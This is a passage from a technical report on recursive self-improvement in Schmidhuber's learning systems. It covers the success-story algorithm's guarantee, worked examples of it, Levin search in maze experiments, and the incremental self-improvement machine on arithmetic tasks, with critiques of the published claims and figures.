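Gradient descent does the improving and never changes, so a critic might say that this network does not improve its own learning. Schmidhuber replied in the San Francisco paper that gradient descent is only the initial procedure. It searches for networks that change their own weights by some other, possibly smarter, rule, and favours those that reduce the total error. He also argued that the basic preference for good results has to stay fixed.

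This reply is correct within a single training sequence, because gradient descent makes no adjustments while the sequence is running and the network itself makes every change to its weights. Over a sequence of twenty tasks, a network could use the first few to improve the way it changes its weights and then learn the remaining ones faster. It could also find further improvements more quickly as a result, so the design allows improvements to compound.

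The reply fails between sequences. Schmidhuber himself called it a major criticism that the final weights are "essentially thrown away" after each sequence. The next sequence starts from the old initial weights, slightly adjusted by gradient descent. The gradient calculation accounts for the changes the network made to itself, but the update formula and the learning rate never change. A network that has become good at rewriting itself therefore cannot use that skill to search for better initial weights.

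The argument that a self-improving system needs some fixed preference does not justify keeping gradient descent fixed, because gradient descent does more than evaluate results. Most definitions of recursive self-improvement would allow the error measure alone, as a fixed evaluator. But gradient descent also computes every lasting change to the initial weights, so the method of producing those changes is fixed too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of current self-improving systems, counts a revised improvement mechanism as a contribution to recursive improvement only if the system keeps it and uses it to produce later versions. The 1993 network can meet that condition during a sequence but not from one sequence to the next.

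Schmidhuber suggested closing the gap by comparing the network's final weights after each sequence with the best set found so far, and starting the next sequence from the better of the two. He noted in a footnote that this would amount to letting the network change its initial weights too. The comparison would stay fixed, but the network itself would produce the lasting changes. He gave the idea only a few sentences and said he would prefer a learner that did not depend on training sequences and learned from one continuous stream of experience. Such a learner is never reset, so it needs another way to undo harmful changes.

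## Theory: what the success-story algorithm guarantees

A learner with one continuous life cannot go back to before a change that turned out badly and try again without it. The success-story algorithm (SSA) offers a partial substitute by undoing changes that were not followed by faster reward. After every check, each change still in force has been followed by a further increase in the rate of reward. The proof makes no assumptions about the environment because it concerns only the learner's own record of time and reward.

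### Saving and undoing changes

The record is a stack, a list in which the newest entry goes on top and comes off first. Before the learner changes part of its policy, it puts a copy of the old part on the stack. At each check, SSA may undo some changes, and it then adds a tag with the current time and the total reward since the learner's "birth". Entries for later changes go above this tag, so each tag represents all the changes the learner made between that check and the next.

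In the version that Schmidhuber and colleagues published in 1997, a check has four steps:

1. If the stack has no tags, SSA adds one and the check ends.
2. Otherwise, SSA calculates the average reward per time step since the newest tag. It does the same for the next older tag or, if there is none, for the learner's whole life.
3. If the first rate is higher than the second, SSA adds a new tag and the check ends.
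4. If not, SSA restores every part of the policy saved above the newest tag, deletes that tag and goes back to step 1.

The clock also runs while the learner is learning and SSA is undoing changes, so a change that leads to long calculations has to bring in enough reward to make up for the time they take.

The 1994 version ran a check after every instruction, except while the learner was modifying itself. The 1997 version checked less often, at times the learner could influence.

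### A worked example

Suppose the stack has a tag from time 100, when total reward was 10, and another from time 200, when it was 25. The algorithm next checks the stack at time 300, when total reward is 45, and then at time 400, when it is 50.

| Period | Reward per step at time 300 | Reward per step at time 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Since birth | 45/300 = 0.150 | 50/400 = 0.125 |
| Since time 100 | 35/200 = 0.175 | 40/300 = 0.133 |
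| Since time 200 | 20/100 = 0.200 | 25/200 = 0.125 |
| Since time 300 | – | 5/100 = 0.050 |

At time 300 the rates rise from top to bottom, so both tags survive and SSA adds a third.

The learner earns only 5 units of reward in the next 100 steps. At time 400, SSA compares the reward rate since the newest tag, 0.050, with the rate since the tag below it, 0.125. Because the first rate is lower, SSA removes the newest tag and undoes the changes made since time 300. It then compares 0.125 with 0.133, so it also removes the tag from time 200 and undoes the changes made between times 200 and 300. The tag from time 100 stays because 0.133 is more than 0.125. The learner now has the policy it had at time 200, and SSA adds a new tag for time 400.

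### The success-story criterion

Let R(t) be the total reward up to the current time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the times of the surviving tags, from oldest to newest, not counting the one that SSA adds at the end of the check. The success-story criterion is:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₙ))/(t − tₙ)

Every period in the formula ends at the current time, and each starts later than the one before. The criterion requires the average reward to be higher the later the period starts. Schmidhuber and colleagues prove that the criterion holds after every check.

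SSA can stop as soon as one comparison succeeds, without looking further down the stack. This is because the reward rate since an older tag is a weighted average of the rate between the older and newer tags and the rate since the newer one. The newer tag therefore passes exactly when reward has come in faster since that tag than between the two tags.

Now suppose that after the last check, each stretch between neighbouring tags had a higher rate than the one before it. At the new check, SSA removes tags from the top until the final stretch has a higher rate than the previous one. Removing a tag merges the stretches on either side of it and doesn't change the older ones, so each stretch still has a higher rate than the one before it. Each term in the formula is the average rate over the stretches from one tag onwards. The next term leaves out the earliest of these stretches, which has the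 lowest rate, so the average rises and the criterion holds.

In the example, the stretches at time 300 have rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. At time 400, after the removals, two are left, with rates of 0.10 and 0.133.

### What the proof leaves open

The 1997 abstract describes SSA as undoing changes that "have not been empirically observed to trigger long-term reward accelerations". "Trigger" suggests a cause, but the proof shows only that faster reward followed the change. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber used the more careful "followed" in the corresponding result and conceded that the learner will never have proof that a particular change caused a gain.

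The proof also does not guarantee future performance. SSA relies on the assumption that changes which have survived so far will remain useful until the next check, which Schmidhuber called temporary in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999). The criterion can hold even when the learner is not doing well at the time of the check. At time 400 in the example, it holds although the learner has earned only 0.05 per step over the last 100 steps, half its rate over the first 100.

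An empty stack also satisfies the criterion, so a learner meets it trivially if it has never changed anything or if SSA has undone all its changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that SSA makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

They also say that no reasonable statement can be made about the speed of improvement, which depends heavily on the environment and the primitives. They point out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had no finite-time guarantee either. SSA is also not guaranteed to find the best policy or to raise reward in every interval of a given length.

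Elsewhere in the paper they write that the system "cannot help getting better". This requires that the environment and the primitives allow changes that lead to lasting accelerations, and that no instruction's probability fall to zero. The learner will then try such changes occasionally, and SSA will keep those that satisfy the criterion. But the wait for a useful change can be very long. If the only useful change needs ten particular choices in a row, and each has fallen to 0.001, the minimum probability used in the 1997 experiment with self-modification, the learner will succeed on average once in 10³⁰ tries.

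Other researchers have sometimes described the result more strongly. Nowostawski, using the method's earlier name, wrote in *EVM* (2009) that it "guarantees lifelong performance improvement". The guarantee covers only which changes remain on the stack, so a learner that never improves can still satisfy it.

Even a real and lasting rise in reward can occur without the learner getting better at learning. An agent that finds a shorter path through a maze earns reward faster, and the algorithm keeps the change, although the agent may be no quicker at finding the next path. Meeting the criterion therefore does not establish benefit in the sense of the four tests, let alone compounding.

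### One experience per change

SSA evaluates each change from a single experience, the average reward since the learner made it, and can compare that average only with the learner's own past performance. Schmidhuber considered this the normal situation for any learner in the real world, and thought earlier methods that assumed exactly repeatable trials were unrealistic.

SSA also keeps or undoes all the changes made between two checks as a single bundle. Schmidhuber chose this design because two changes may help in combination although either one alone would do harm, and separate tests would reject both. The disadvantage is that a harmful change can survive if other changes in its bundle help enough. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), which describes an independent implementation at the University of Southampton, reports signs of this. Some of its learners could enlarge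 a neural network as well as adjust it, and SSA seemed not to detect small losses from added parts when other changes in the same bundle brought larger gains.

SSA also cannot undo all the effects of a policy change. It restores the earlier policy, but not the earlier state of the world or of the learner's working memory. A robot that has locked itself in a room is still there after its old policy is restored, so its rate of reward may not return to its earlier level.

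### A harmful change that survives by luck

Schmidhuber himself raised the possibility that a surviving change was a fluke. No published critic discussed here works through the problem in full, so the cases below and the argument drawn from them are this report's own.

Suppose a learner's policy has a 10 percent chance of earning one unit of reward at each step. In the first 100 steps it earns 8 units instead of the expected 10. It would earn 8 or fewer about a third of the time. SSA adds its first tag, and the learner then makes a change that lowers its true rate to 9 percent. Over the next 100 steps it earns 9 units. The rate since the change is 0.090, which is higher than the rate since birth (17/200 = 0.085), so SSA keeps the harmful change.

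Later checks can't expose the mistake. Suppose the learner goes on earning 9 percent until 10,000 steps after the change. The rate since the change is still 0.090, and the rate since birth is 908/10,100, or 0.0899, so the change survives again. Its survival depends on whether 0.090 is more than the 0.080 of the first 100 steps, and that figure can never be corrected because later checks add evidence only about the period after the change.

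Even if nothing the learner does has any effect, SSA will keep some changes. If the checks are equally spaced and the reward in each stretch is an independent random draw from the same distribution, with no ties, the expected number of surviving tags after n checks is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, by a standard result about random walks. That is about four tags after 100 checks and between six and seven after 1,000. Schmidhuber and colleagues correctly write that the criterion cannot justify permanent changes in a random environment, but some unjustified changes would still survive there. Because luck adds tags so slowly, a long stack is better evidence of a real rise in reward than a short one.

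Their definition of learning to learn excludes improvement by luck, but SSA does not. SSA measures the effects of earlier changes, as they require, but this measurement does not distinguish a lucky change from a useful one. Applying their definition to a particular run therefore requires evidence beyond the learner's stack, such as repeated runs from different random starting points or a control run without self-modification.

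### Tasks that become easier or harder

Tasks that get easier over time are a bigger problem than luck, because they can produce a stack of any height. If the tasks get slightly easier after every check, a learner whose changes have no effect will keep all its tags.

The numbers from the worked example show how SSA can keep a harmful change because the tasks got easier. The learner earned 10 units in its first 100 steps and 15 in the next 100. Suppose the tasks became three times as easy at time 100, so that the old policy would have earned 30, and a change made at the same moment halved the learner's earnings. SSA measures a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 units per step, so it keeps the change, and it continues to keep it if the tasks stay easy. If they instead return to their old difficulty at time 200, the learner earns only 0.05 per step. By time 300 the rate since the change has fallen to 0.10,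 which equals the rate since birth, and SSA removes the change.

SSA can also make the reverse mistake and undo a helpful change. Suppose a change at time 100 doubles the learner's reward rate from 0.10 to 0.20, and at time 200 the tasks become four times as hard. The learner now earns 0.05 per step, but without the change it would earn only 0.025. By time 400 the rate since the change has dropped to 0.10, the same as the rate since birth, so SSA undoes the change and the learner's earnings fall by half.

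Schmidhuber argued in 1994 that if the task changed, SSA would tend to undo policy changes in reverse order until the policy suited both the old task and the new one. It would undo all of them only if the strategies from the first task were useless for the second. The last example contradicts this, because the change was useful for both tasks. He was right, however, that a learner without outside information cannot tell whether its reward has changed because of the tasks or because of its own earlier actions.

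An experimenter, who does have outside information, can choose a task sequence that makes the result easier to interpret. If the tasks get harder and reward still comes faster, the change in tasks cannot explain the rise. Schmidhuber and colleagues mostly used sequences of this kind in 1997, so the objection about easier tasks applies more to the guarantee than to those experiments.

### Can later checks correct the mistakes?

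The main reply to both objections is that SSA never accepts a change permanently. As Schmidhuber and colleagues put it, "No bias shift is safe forever", and a change that has survived many checks can still fail the next one. Schmidhuber wrote in 1994 that a harmful change usually survives because later, useful changes have more than made up for it. The learner can also cancel an old change by making a new one.

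The first part of this reply works well for a change that survived because a lucky period followed it. When the luck runs out, the rate since the change falls and SSA removes it. Something similar happened in the Southampton study. The number of recent changes on the learners' stacks peaked suddenly at the end of a run, because those changes had been through only a few checks and SSA had not yet removed the bad ones. So the number of recent changes on a stack is always higher than the number that will last.

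The reply does not work for a change that survived because of an unlucky period before it, as in the case of the 8 units. The remedy there is to wait longer between checks. With 10,000 steps before the change instead of 100, the learner would have to earn fewer than 900 units out of an expected 1,000 for such a change to survive, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. Schmidhuber (2011) claimed in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the learner itself extends its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. It may learn to do this, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A newly started learner has also had no chance to learn to wait, and all later tags depend on its first ones.

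Old changes are also hard to remove. SSA can reach a tag only after removing every tag above it, and a high average reward built up over a long period falls slowly. If the learner in the worked example kept earning 0.05 per step after time 400, the tag from time 100 would survive until time 600. In his 1994 experiments, Schmidhuber found that SSA rarely undid changes older than the ten most recent surviving bouts of self-modification. Once the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed extremely safe. This is what one would expect whether the early changes were good or merely protected by a low baseline.

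Memory is another limit because the stack can grow indefinitely, as the Southampton study also notes. Schmidhuber suggested overwriting the oldest entries when space ran out. SSA could then no longer undo the changes those entries recorded, so the changes would remain unless the learner happened to reverse them. He reported that none of his experiments came close to filling the stack.

### An evaluator that the learner cannot change

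The learner can change its policy, including how it makes those changes, but it cannot change SSA. The 1994 abstract nevertheless promised self-improvement "without significant theoretical limitations". That claim rests on the programming language, in which the learner could write any learning algorithm that fits in the computer's memory. SSA still determines which of the learner's changes are kept.

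The following argument is also the report's own. Suppose the learner discovers a better way to test its own changes, by alternating between the old and the new policy over many short stretches, so that luck and changes in the tasks affect both about equally. This test would give much stronger evidence than SSA's before-and-after comparison. The learner could use it to decide which changes to make, but SSA would still undo a well-tested change if the tasks then became hard enough. The learner might save its test results in working memory, which SSA does not revert, and make the same change again. But the instructions for reading those results are part of the policy, so SSA may have undone them too.

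So the learner can improve how it judges its own changes, but SSA's cruder, fixed rule still decides which changes are kept. This does not limit how good the policy can become. When reward is steady and checks are far apart, SSA will mostly judge changes correctly, and the fixed rule does little harm. It does more harm when reward is noisy or the tasks keep changing, which is where a better way of judging changes would be most valuable.

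The criterion also sets no minimum size for a gain. If a learner can receive at most one unit of reward per step, successive stretches with reward rates of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on satisfy it forever, although each gain is half the previous one. SSA also doesn't measure whether improvements are becoming quicker to find. It credits an early change with all the reward that came later, which favours changes that help later changes succeed, but an early change that contributed nothing to the later gains gets the same credit.

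Letting the learner rewrite SSA would not be safe, because the learner could then approve all its own changes. The Gödel machine avoids this by requiring proofs. SSA needs only a clock, a running total of reward and enough memory for the stack, so Schmidhuber could run it on an ordinary workstation in 1994.

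## Experiments with a fixed learning rule in mazes

The success-story algorithm (SSA) can undo changes but cannot make them, so it needs a separate learning method. Schmidhuber and colleagues used Levin search in simulated mazes for the first two experiments in their 1997 paper. In the first experiment, the search did not learn from experience. In the second, it learned from earlier successes using a fixed formula, and in some runs SSA undid some of the resulting changes.

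### Levin search

Leonid Levin published this method in 1973. It looks for a program that solves a given problem, and it needs a probability for every possible program and a way of checking solutions. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes a simple version that starts with T = 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Test every program, stopping each one when its running time reaches its probability multiplied by T.
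2. If no program has solved the problem, double T and start again.

Suppose one program has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and solves the problem in 50 steps, while another has a probability of 1 in 10,000 but needs only 5 steps. Both need a T of more than 50,000, so the search finds them in the same round, when T is 65,536. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so no round takes more than T steps, and the rounds up to and including this one take at most 131,071 steps in total. A program stuck in an endless loop does little harm because it runs out of time.

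For a broad class of problems, Levin search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for the job, whatever the size of the problem. That factor is larger for less probable programs. For a program of 20 instructions, each drawn from nine equally likely ones, it is more than 10¹⁹. Schaul and Schmidhuber write in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that this potentially huge slowdown has kept people from using the method much in practice. They reduced it by supplying a few powerful instructions suited to the task, which made useful programs short. The maze instructions of 1997 were similarly suited to their task. They also did not form a universal programming language, so the search covered only a restricted set of programs.

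Researchers still use the same trade-off between probability and time. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies a later variant, Levin tree search, to the reasoning of language models. Levin tree search divides the number of steps on a path by the path's probability and explores the path with the lowest result first.

### One large maze

The first maze measured 39 by 38 fields, of which 952 were free, and the shortest path from start to goal took 127 steps. McCallum's earlier maze for this kind of problem had only 23 free fields.

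The agent could detect only whether a wall blocked its way and whether the fields to its left and right were free, so it could not tell many places apart. Eight of its nine instructions made it walk forward until one of these conditions held and then turn left, turn right or, in two cases, keep its direction. The ninth, a jump, sent the program back to a chosen line a chosen number of times. Every program began with the agent at the start and ended if the agent hit a wall.

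Levin search took 97,395,311 steps to find a program that followed a shortest path. The program has four lines, two of them jumps. It makes the agent walk to the fifth opening on its left and turn left, six times in all. Each line's instruction had a probability of 1/9, and each jump also needed the right target line (1/4) and the right number of repetitions (1/6). The program's probability was therefore about 1 in 3.8 million, which is high enough for a systematic search to find it.

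For comparison, Schmidhuber and colleagues ran random search and three variants of Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation the agent can distinguish. The first variant could see which field the agent was on. It solved the maze in 694,933 steps on average over 10 runs, about 140 times faster than Levin search, but knowing the agent's position makes the problem much easier. The second variant could see only which of the four neighbouring fields were blocked, and the third only its own last five instructions. Neither solved the maze within a billion steps in five runs, and random search didn't either.

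The third variant's failure is the most informative. The agent has to pass four openings and turn at the fifth. All five look alike, but a record of the last five instructions is enough to count them. The correct behaviour would have needed only ten of the table's 37,449 entries. Levin search looked for a short program instead, and the jump instruction made it possible to count in few instructions. The other methods did not have the jump instruction, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the search method from that of the instruction.

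This experiment tested search. The probabilities stayed equal, and nothing the agent did on one attempt changed how the search chose the next program. A second search of the same maze would have taken about as long as the first. Schmidhuber and colleagues presented the result as a prelude to the next experiment. They also had the search solve one maze repeatedly and learn from each success. Later searches found the goal almost at once, which the researchers called "not very interesting" because the learner already had the answer.

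### Learning from each success

Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, introduced the adaptive version, which resembles the method that Schmidhuber had tried and dropped in 1994. Each line of a program has its own set of instruction probabilities. When the search finds a solution, the probability p of the instruction used on each line rises:

p ← p + γ(1 − p)

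The probabilities of all the other instructions on that line fall:

p ← (1 − γ)p

The learning rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. The target lines and repetition counts of jumps have their own probabilities, which change in the same way. The next search uses the new probabilities.

With nine equally likely instructions and a learning rate of 0.05, the probability of a successful instruction rises from 0.111 to 0.156. A successful program of four lines without jumps becomes 3.8 times as probable as before. With a learning rate of 0.32 it becomes about 160 times as probable, so the search finds it again much sooner.

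A success makes programs that differ from the successful one less probable. With a learning rate of 0.95, a four-line program that shares no lines with the successful one becomes 160,000 times less probable. If the next task needs that program, the search will take far longer than if the learner had never succeeded. Schmidhuber later called these changes "rather arbitrary" and prone to overfitting, meaning that they can fit the last problem so closely that they slow the search for the next solution.

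Some current methods also repeat a cycle of searching and learning from the solutions. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025) describes one in which a neural network guides the search and learns from each solution. If problems remain unsolved, the next round gets a new time budget.

### Seven goals in a smaller maze

The second experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The first goal set contained goals 1 to 4, and each of the three later sets added the next goal. One simulation had 40 epochs, ten for each set, and in every epoch the agent had to find all the goals in the current set, nearest first. For each goal it earned a reward of 1 divided by the length of its path, and the probabilities changed after every success.

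Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the adaptive search with and without SSA. They tested each version both with and without resetting all probabilities to equal values whenever the goal set changed. With resets, experience could carry over only within a set. The table shows how many thousands of steps each method needed to find all the goals in a set the first time it was given that set.

| Method | Resets | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
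|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | – | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive search | yes | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive search with SSA | yes | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive search | no | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive search with SSA | no | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from adaptive search with resets and without SSA. It began the fourth set with equal probabilities, as plain Levin search did. Plain search needed 17.3 million steps for goal 7 alone. Adaptive search found goals 1 to 6, changing its probabilities after each, and then goal 7, all within 650,000 steps. One pass through the easier goals therefore made the hardest one at least 26 times faster to find.

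The lower figures without resets are harder to interpret. By the time this learner reached the fourth set, it had found goals 1 to 6 in each of the previous ten epochs. Part of its advantage there came from remembering those goals, and the 289,000 steps exclude the steps it took in the first 30 epochs.

Experience also slowed learning on the second set, which added goal 5. The learner that kept its experience needed 487,000 steps, while the one whose experience had just been reset needed 382,000. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed this to overtraining on the first four goals. With SSA, both learners needed fewer steps, but the one with resets was still faster.

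### What SSA added

SSA reduced the steps for the whole simulation in both conditions. The total fell from 1.67 million to 1.05 million with resets, and from 1.82 million to 873,000 without them. Schmidhuber and colleagues express these reductions as speed-ups of 60 and 108 percent, which correspond to 37 and 52 percent fewer steps.

In this simulation, carrying experience over from set to set reduced the total number of steps only when SSA could undo part of that experience. Without SSA, a learner that kept all its experience took more steps than one that lost it at every new set.

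Learning without resets saved steps only in total, however. In the last epoch of the fourth set, the learner with SSA and resets needed 2,673 steps to find all seven goals, compared with 4,728 for the one without resets. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed this to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions, which helped the learner find acceptable programs quickly but not the best ones. Restarting from scratch also did best in cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a 2026 rerun with a tiny maze and a different learning rule.

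They traced what SSA did in only one case, goal 5. The most probable program for reaching it had four lines. The first two made the agent walk to a wall and turn left twelve times, and the third and fourth each made it walk to a wall and turn right. The best program for goal 6 differed only in its last line, which had to be a jump that repeated the third line three more times. After the learner succeeded with goal 5, the probabilities favoured a walking instruction on the fourth line. To find goal 6 quickly, it needed different probabilities for that line's instruction, the jump's target and the number of repetitions.

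The learner could have reached goal 5 by the same path with a program that ended in a jump back to the third line. This program is less probable at first, so the search tends to miss it. If the learner had found it, goal 6 would have required a smaller change.

SSA solved the problem more crudely. When too much time had passed without enough new reward, it undid the recent changes, which made jumps more likely again before the learner had found goal 6. In the published procedure SSA runs only between searches, so a search for goal 6 must first have failed by reaching its preset time limit. The gain from SSA was largest in the third set, which added goal 6. Without resets, the steps fell from 192,000 to 85,000 with SSA.

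Each new goal set lowered the rate of reward because its extra goal took longer to find. SSA tends to undo changes when tasks get harder, whether or not those changes caused the drop in reward, so it did not have to recognize overfitting. Here, undoing them moved the probabilities back towards equality just when the learner needed to try something new.

A simpler form of forgetting might also have helped. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not compare SSA with a rule that undid changes at random or moved all probabilities partway back towards equality whenever the goal set changed. Their closest comparison was with a full reset. SSA without resets took fewer steps in total than either version with resets, so partial forgetting beat complete forgetting, but this does not show whether SSA's choice of which changes to undo made the difference.

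At the end of the simulation with resets, 61 changes to individual sets of probabilities were still in force with SSA and 377 without it. In the simulation without resets, the numbers were 63 and 996. Schmidhuber and colleagues conclude that SSA kept only about 16 and 6 percent of all changes. But each percentage compares two separate runs with different learning rates. Neither is based on the total number of changes that the learner with SSA made, so the share that survived could be different.

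### Choosing the learning rate

People chose γ. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried all 95 values from 0.01 to 0.95, in steps of 0.01, and used the one that gave the fewest steps over the whole simulation. They did this separately for each version of the learner:

| Method | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive search with SSA | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Without SSA, a learner that kept its experience worked only with small learning rates and failed on many goals with large ones. With SSA, the learner found every goal at every rate tested, within about 100 million steps. This is a stronger result than the speed-ups at the best rates, because it holds across 95 settings and does not depend on picking the right one. It also fits the update rule, since a high rate makes alternative programs extremely improbable and SSA can reverse that before the next search.

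SSA may also have helped indirectly by making a higher rate safe. Without SSA, the learner that kept its experience had to use a rate of 0.05, so it probably took longer to make even familiar goals easy to find. In the last epoch of the fourth set, it still needed 9,321 steps, twice as many as it needed with SSA.

The published totals leave out the steps spent choosing the learning rate. For the learner with SSA and no resets, the best simulation took 873,000 steps, so trying all 95 rates must have taken at least 83 million. Plain Levin search has no learning rate to choose, but it never learns from earlier epochs, so it would need about 394 million steps for all 40. The adaptive learner is still faster when the tuning is included, but by a factor of less than 5 instead of about 450. Someone willing to accept slower learning could skip the tuning, since every rate worked with SSA.

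### Missing run counts and variances

For the first experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues give the number of runs for the other methods, but only a single figure for Levin search, under the heading "Typical result". They mention similar results in many other mazes but give no numbers. For the second experiment, they report neither the number of runs nor any variance. One chart's caption refers to an average number of steps, but they do not explain what they averaged over.

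The learner with SSA also had random noise of up to 0.05 added to its learning rate, because noise tended to help it slightly and to hurt the learner without SSA. Its results could therefore vary between runs, and each published figure comes from the best of 95 settings, chosen on the same tasks used to report the results. Smaller differences, such as the 26 percent advantage on the fourth set, could therefore be partly luck, but the reduction from 27.8 million steps to a few hundred thousand is much too large to explain that way.

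The reported speed-ups are also inconsistent. In the text, the gain from SSA without resets ranges from 13 to 26 percent, but the step counts for the third set give 126 percent, so the 26 is probably missing a digit.

The comparison with and without SSA takes each version at its best, which is fair to both, but it is not strictly controlled because the learning rate and the noise changed along with SSA. Together with the results across learning rates, it supports the conclusion that SSA made a given learning rule faster and more robust on these tasks.

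### Transfer and the test of use

Schmidhuber and colleagues accurately described the second experiment as incremental learning and inductive transfer. Solutions to the easier goals made useful instructions more probable, so the learner found harder goals sooner. The tasks suited this kind of learning because all seven goals were in the same maze and the solutions to neighbouring goals could differ by a single line.

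A defender of the experiment could argue that the learner passes the use test. It solves new tasks by searching in an order determined by its probabilities, and its own successes changed those probabilities. On this view, it became better at finding solutions and so better at learning.

But by this argument, nearly all transfer would count as self-improvement, because useful knowledge generally affects how a learner approaches its next task. In the second experiment, the learner succeeded 220 times and learned from each success using the same formula. The speed-up is real, but the learner had no instruction for changing that formula, so it fails the access test and therefore also the tests of use and benefit.

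Schmidhuber agreed in 2004, writing that adaptive Levin search "has a fixed prewired method" for changing its probabilities and cannot improve that method through experience. His 2020 definition of metalearning leads to the same conclusion. The learner would at least have tuned its own learning if it could have discovered that a rate of 0.05 suited one condition and 0.32 another, but in these experiments only the researchers could discover that, by rerunning the simulation.

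## Experiments in which the learner changed its own learning instructions

The other learner in the 1997 paper, incremental self-improvement (IS), could change its own learning instructions, unlike adaptive Levin search. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested IS on a series of arithmetic problems. The strongest experimental evidence for recursive self-improvement in this period comes from that run and from experiments on two toy problems in 1994 and two simulated games in 1996.

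### The IS machine

The machine's memory consists of work cells and program cells. Work cells hold ordinary numbers, such as the inputs to a problem and the learner's answer. Each program cell has a list of probabilities, one for every whole number that could appear in it. Together, these lists make up the policy.

A pointer marks the current program cell. The machine draws a number from that cell's list and treats it as an instruction. It then draws the instruction's arguments from the lists of the following cells, executes the instruction and moves the pointer on. The arithmetic experiment used 50 program cells, 7 work cells and 7 instructions, each of which takes up four program cells:

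| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add(a, b, c) | adds work cells a and b and writes the result into work cell c |
| 1 | Sub(a, b, c) | subtracts b from a in the same way |
| 2 | Mul(a, b, c) | multiplies a and b in the same way |
| 3 | Mov(a, b) | copies work cell a into work cell b |
| 4 | JumpHome | sends the pointer back to program cell 0 |
| 5 | IncProb(a, b, c) | raises the probability of the number c in program cell 7a + b by 15 percent |
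| 6 | EndSelfMod(a) | ends a burst of self-modification |

At the start, every number in every program cell has a probability of 1/7. IncProb is the only instruction that changes the policy. After raising a probability, the machine rescales that cell's probabilities to add up to 1 again, and keeps each one at or above 0.001. IncProb can change the probabilities in all but one of the program cells, including those from which the machine draws IncProb and its arguments.

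The first IncProb instruction after a check by the success-story algorithm (SSA) starts a period of self-modification, and the EndSelfMod instruction ends it. IncProb then has no effect until the learner has received a set number of further rewards and SSA runs its next check. In the general design, EndSelfMod's argument sets this number, but Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed it at five in the arithmetic experiment.

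This learner has less control over its own changes than its predecessor had. In the 1994 machine, the instructions that changed probabilities took their targets from work cells, so the learner could calculate which probability to change. In the arithmetic experiment, the targets come straight from the program cells and no instruction tests a condition, so what the learner reads or calculates can affect what it does next only through the reward. It can come to favour some changes over others, but it cannot calculate a change from an error, as gradient descent does. It passes the access test, though the changes it can make are much more limited than those of a learner that can write any learning algorithm.

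### One burst of self-modification

Suppose SSA has just run a check and the pointer is at program cell 8. The machine draws a 5, which means IncProb, and then draws the arguments 1, 5 and 5 from cells 9, 10 and 11. The target is cell 7 × 1 + 5 = 12, and the number to favour there is 5, so the learner will make IncProb itself more likely in cell 12. The machine saves the cell's old list of probabilities on SSA's stack, then raises the probability of 5 from 0.143 to 0.161 after rescaling. The probabilities of the other six numbers fall to 0.140 each.

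The pointer moves to cell 12, where the machine draws another IncProb. The first change made this draw slightly more likely. The arguments are 2, 2 and 2, so the target is cell 16 and the number to favour is 2, which means Mul. The machine saves the old list for cell 16 and raises the probability of drawing Mul there too.

At cell 16 the machine draws a 6, the number for EndSelfMod, which ends the burst of self-modification. IncProb then has no effect until five more rewards have arrived. At that point, SSA either keeps both changes or undoes both.

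The machine handles both changes the same way, although the first affects how the learner learns and the second affects how it does arithmetic. With equal probabilities, a burst contains two changes on average, and one change in seven raises the probability of IncProb's number in some cell. Such a learner is almost certain to change its own learning instructions during a long run, so the use test is easy to pass.

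### Five functions of increasing difficulty

The learner had to compute five functions, in this order: x + y, x + y − z, (x + y − z)², (x + y − z)⁴ and (x + y − z)⁸. In each trial, random values of x, y and z appeared in work cells 0, 1 and 2. The trial ended with a reward of 1 when work cell 6 held the right answer to within 0.0001. Each function changed into the next in 100 small steps, and a step happened only when the rate of reward had risen by more than a set amount over the last two trials.

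After about 940 million instruction cycles and 100 million trials, the learner could compute the fifth function almost perfectly. It had modified itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those modifications were still in force. The figure of 200 seems too low. The final policy has 21 probabilities of about 0.85 or more, all of which started at 0.143. If each change raises a probability by 15 percent, raising all 21 that far takes nearly 300 changes even without the rescaling, and every change in force should be on the stack.

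Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution to the fifth function, so they credit the learner with a speed-up of about a billion times. Their estimate is close to 7²⁰, the number of ways to fill the 20 program cells that hold five arithmetic instructions. But random search doesn't learn from the four easier functions or from its earlier attempts. Almost any method that learned from its successes would be enormously faster on these tasks. The speed-up therefore measures the benefit of learning step by step, whether or not the learner also improved how it learned.

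### How often the learner modified itself

To look for recursion, Schmidhuber and colleagues plotted the number of self-modifying instructions that the learner executed in each million cycles. The number rose steeply soon after the start and fell near the end. In their account, the learner used self-modification to make self-modification more frequent, then cut back on it when there was nothing more to learn. But they wrote that the plot gives only a "vague idea" of what is going on, and that it is "quite difficult" to find out how far the learner used its self-modifying instructions to learn how to use them.

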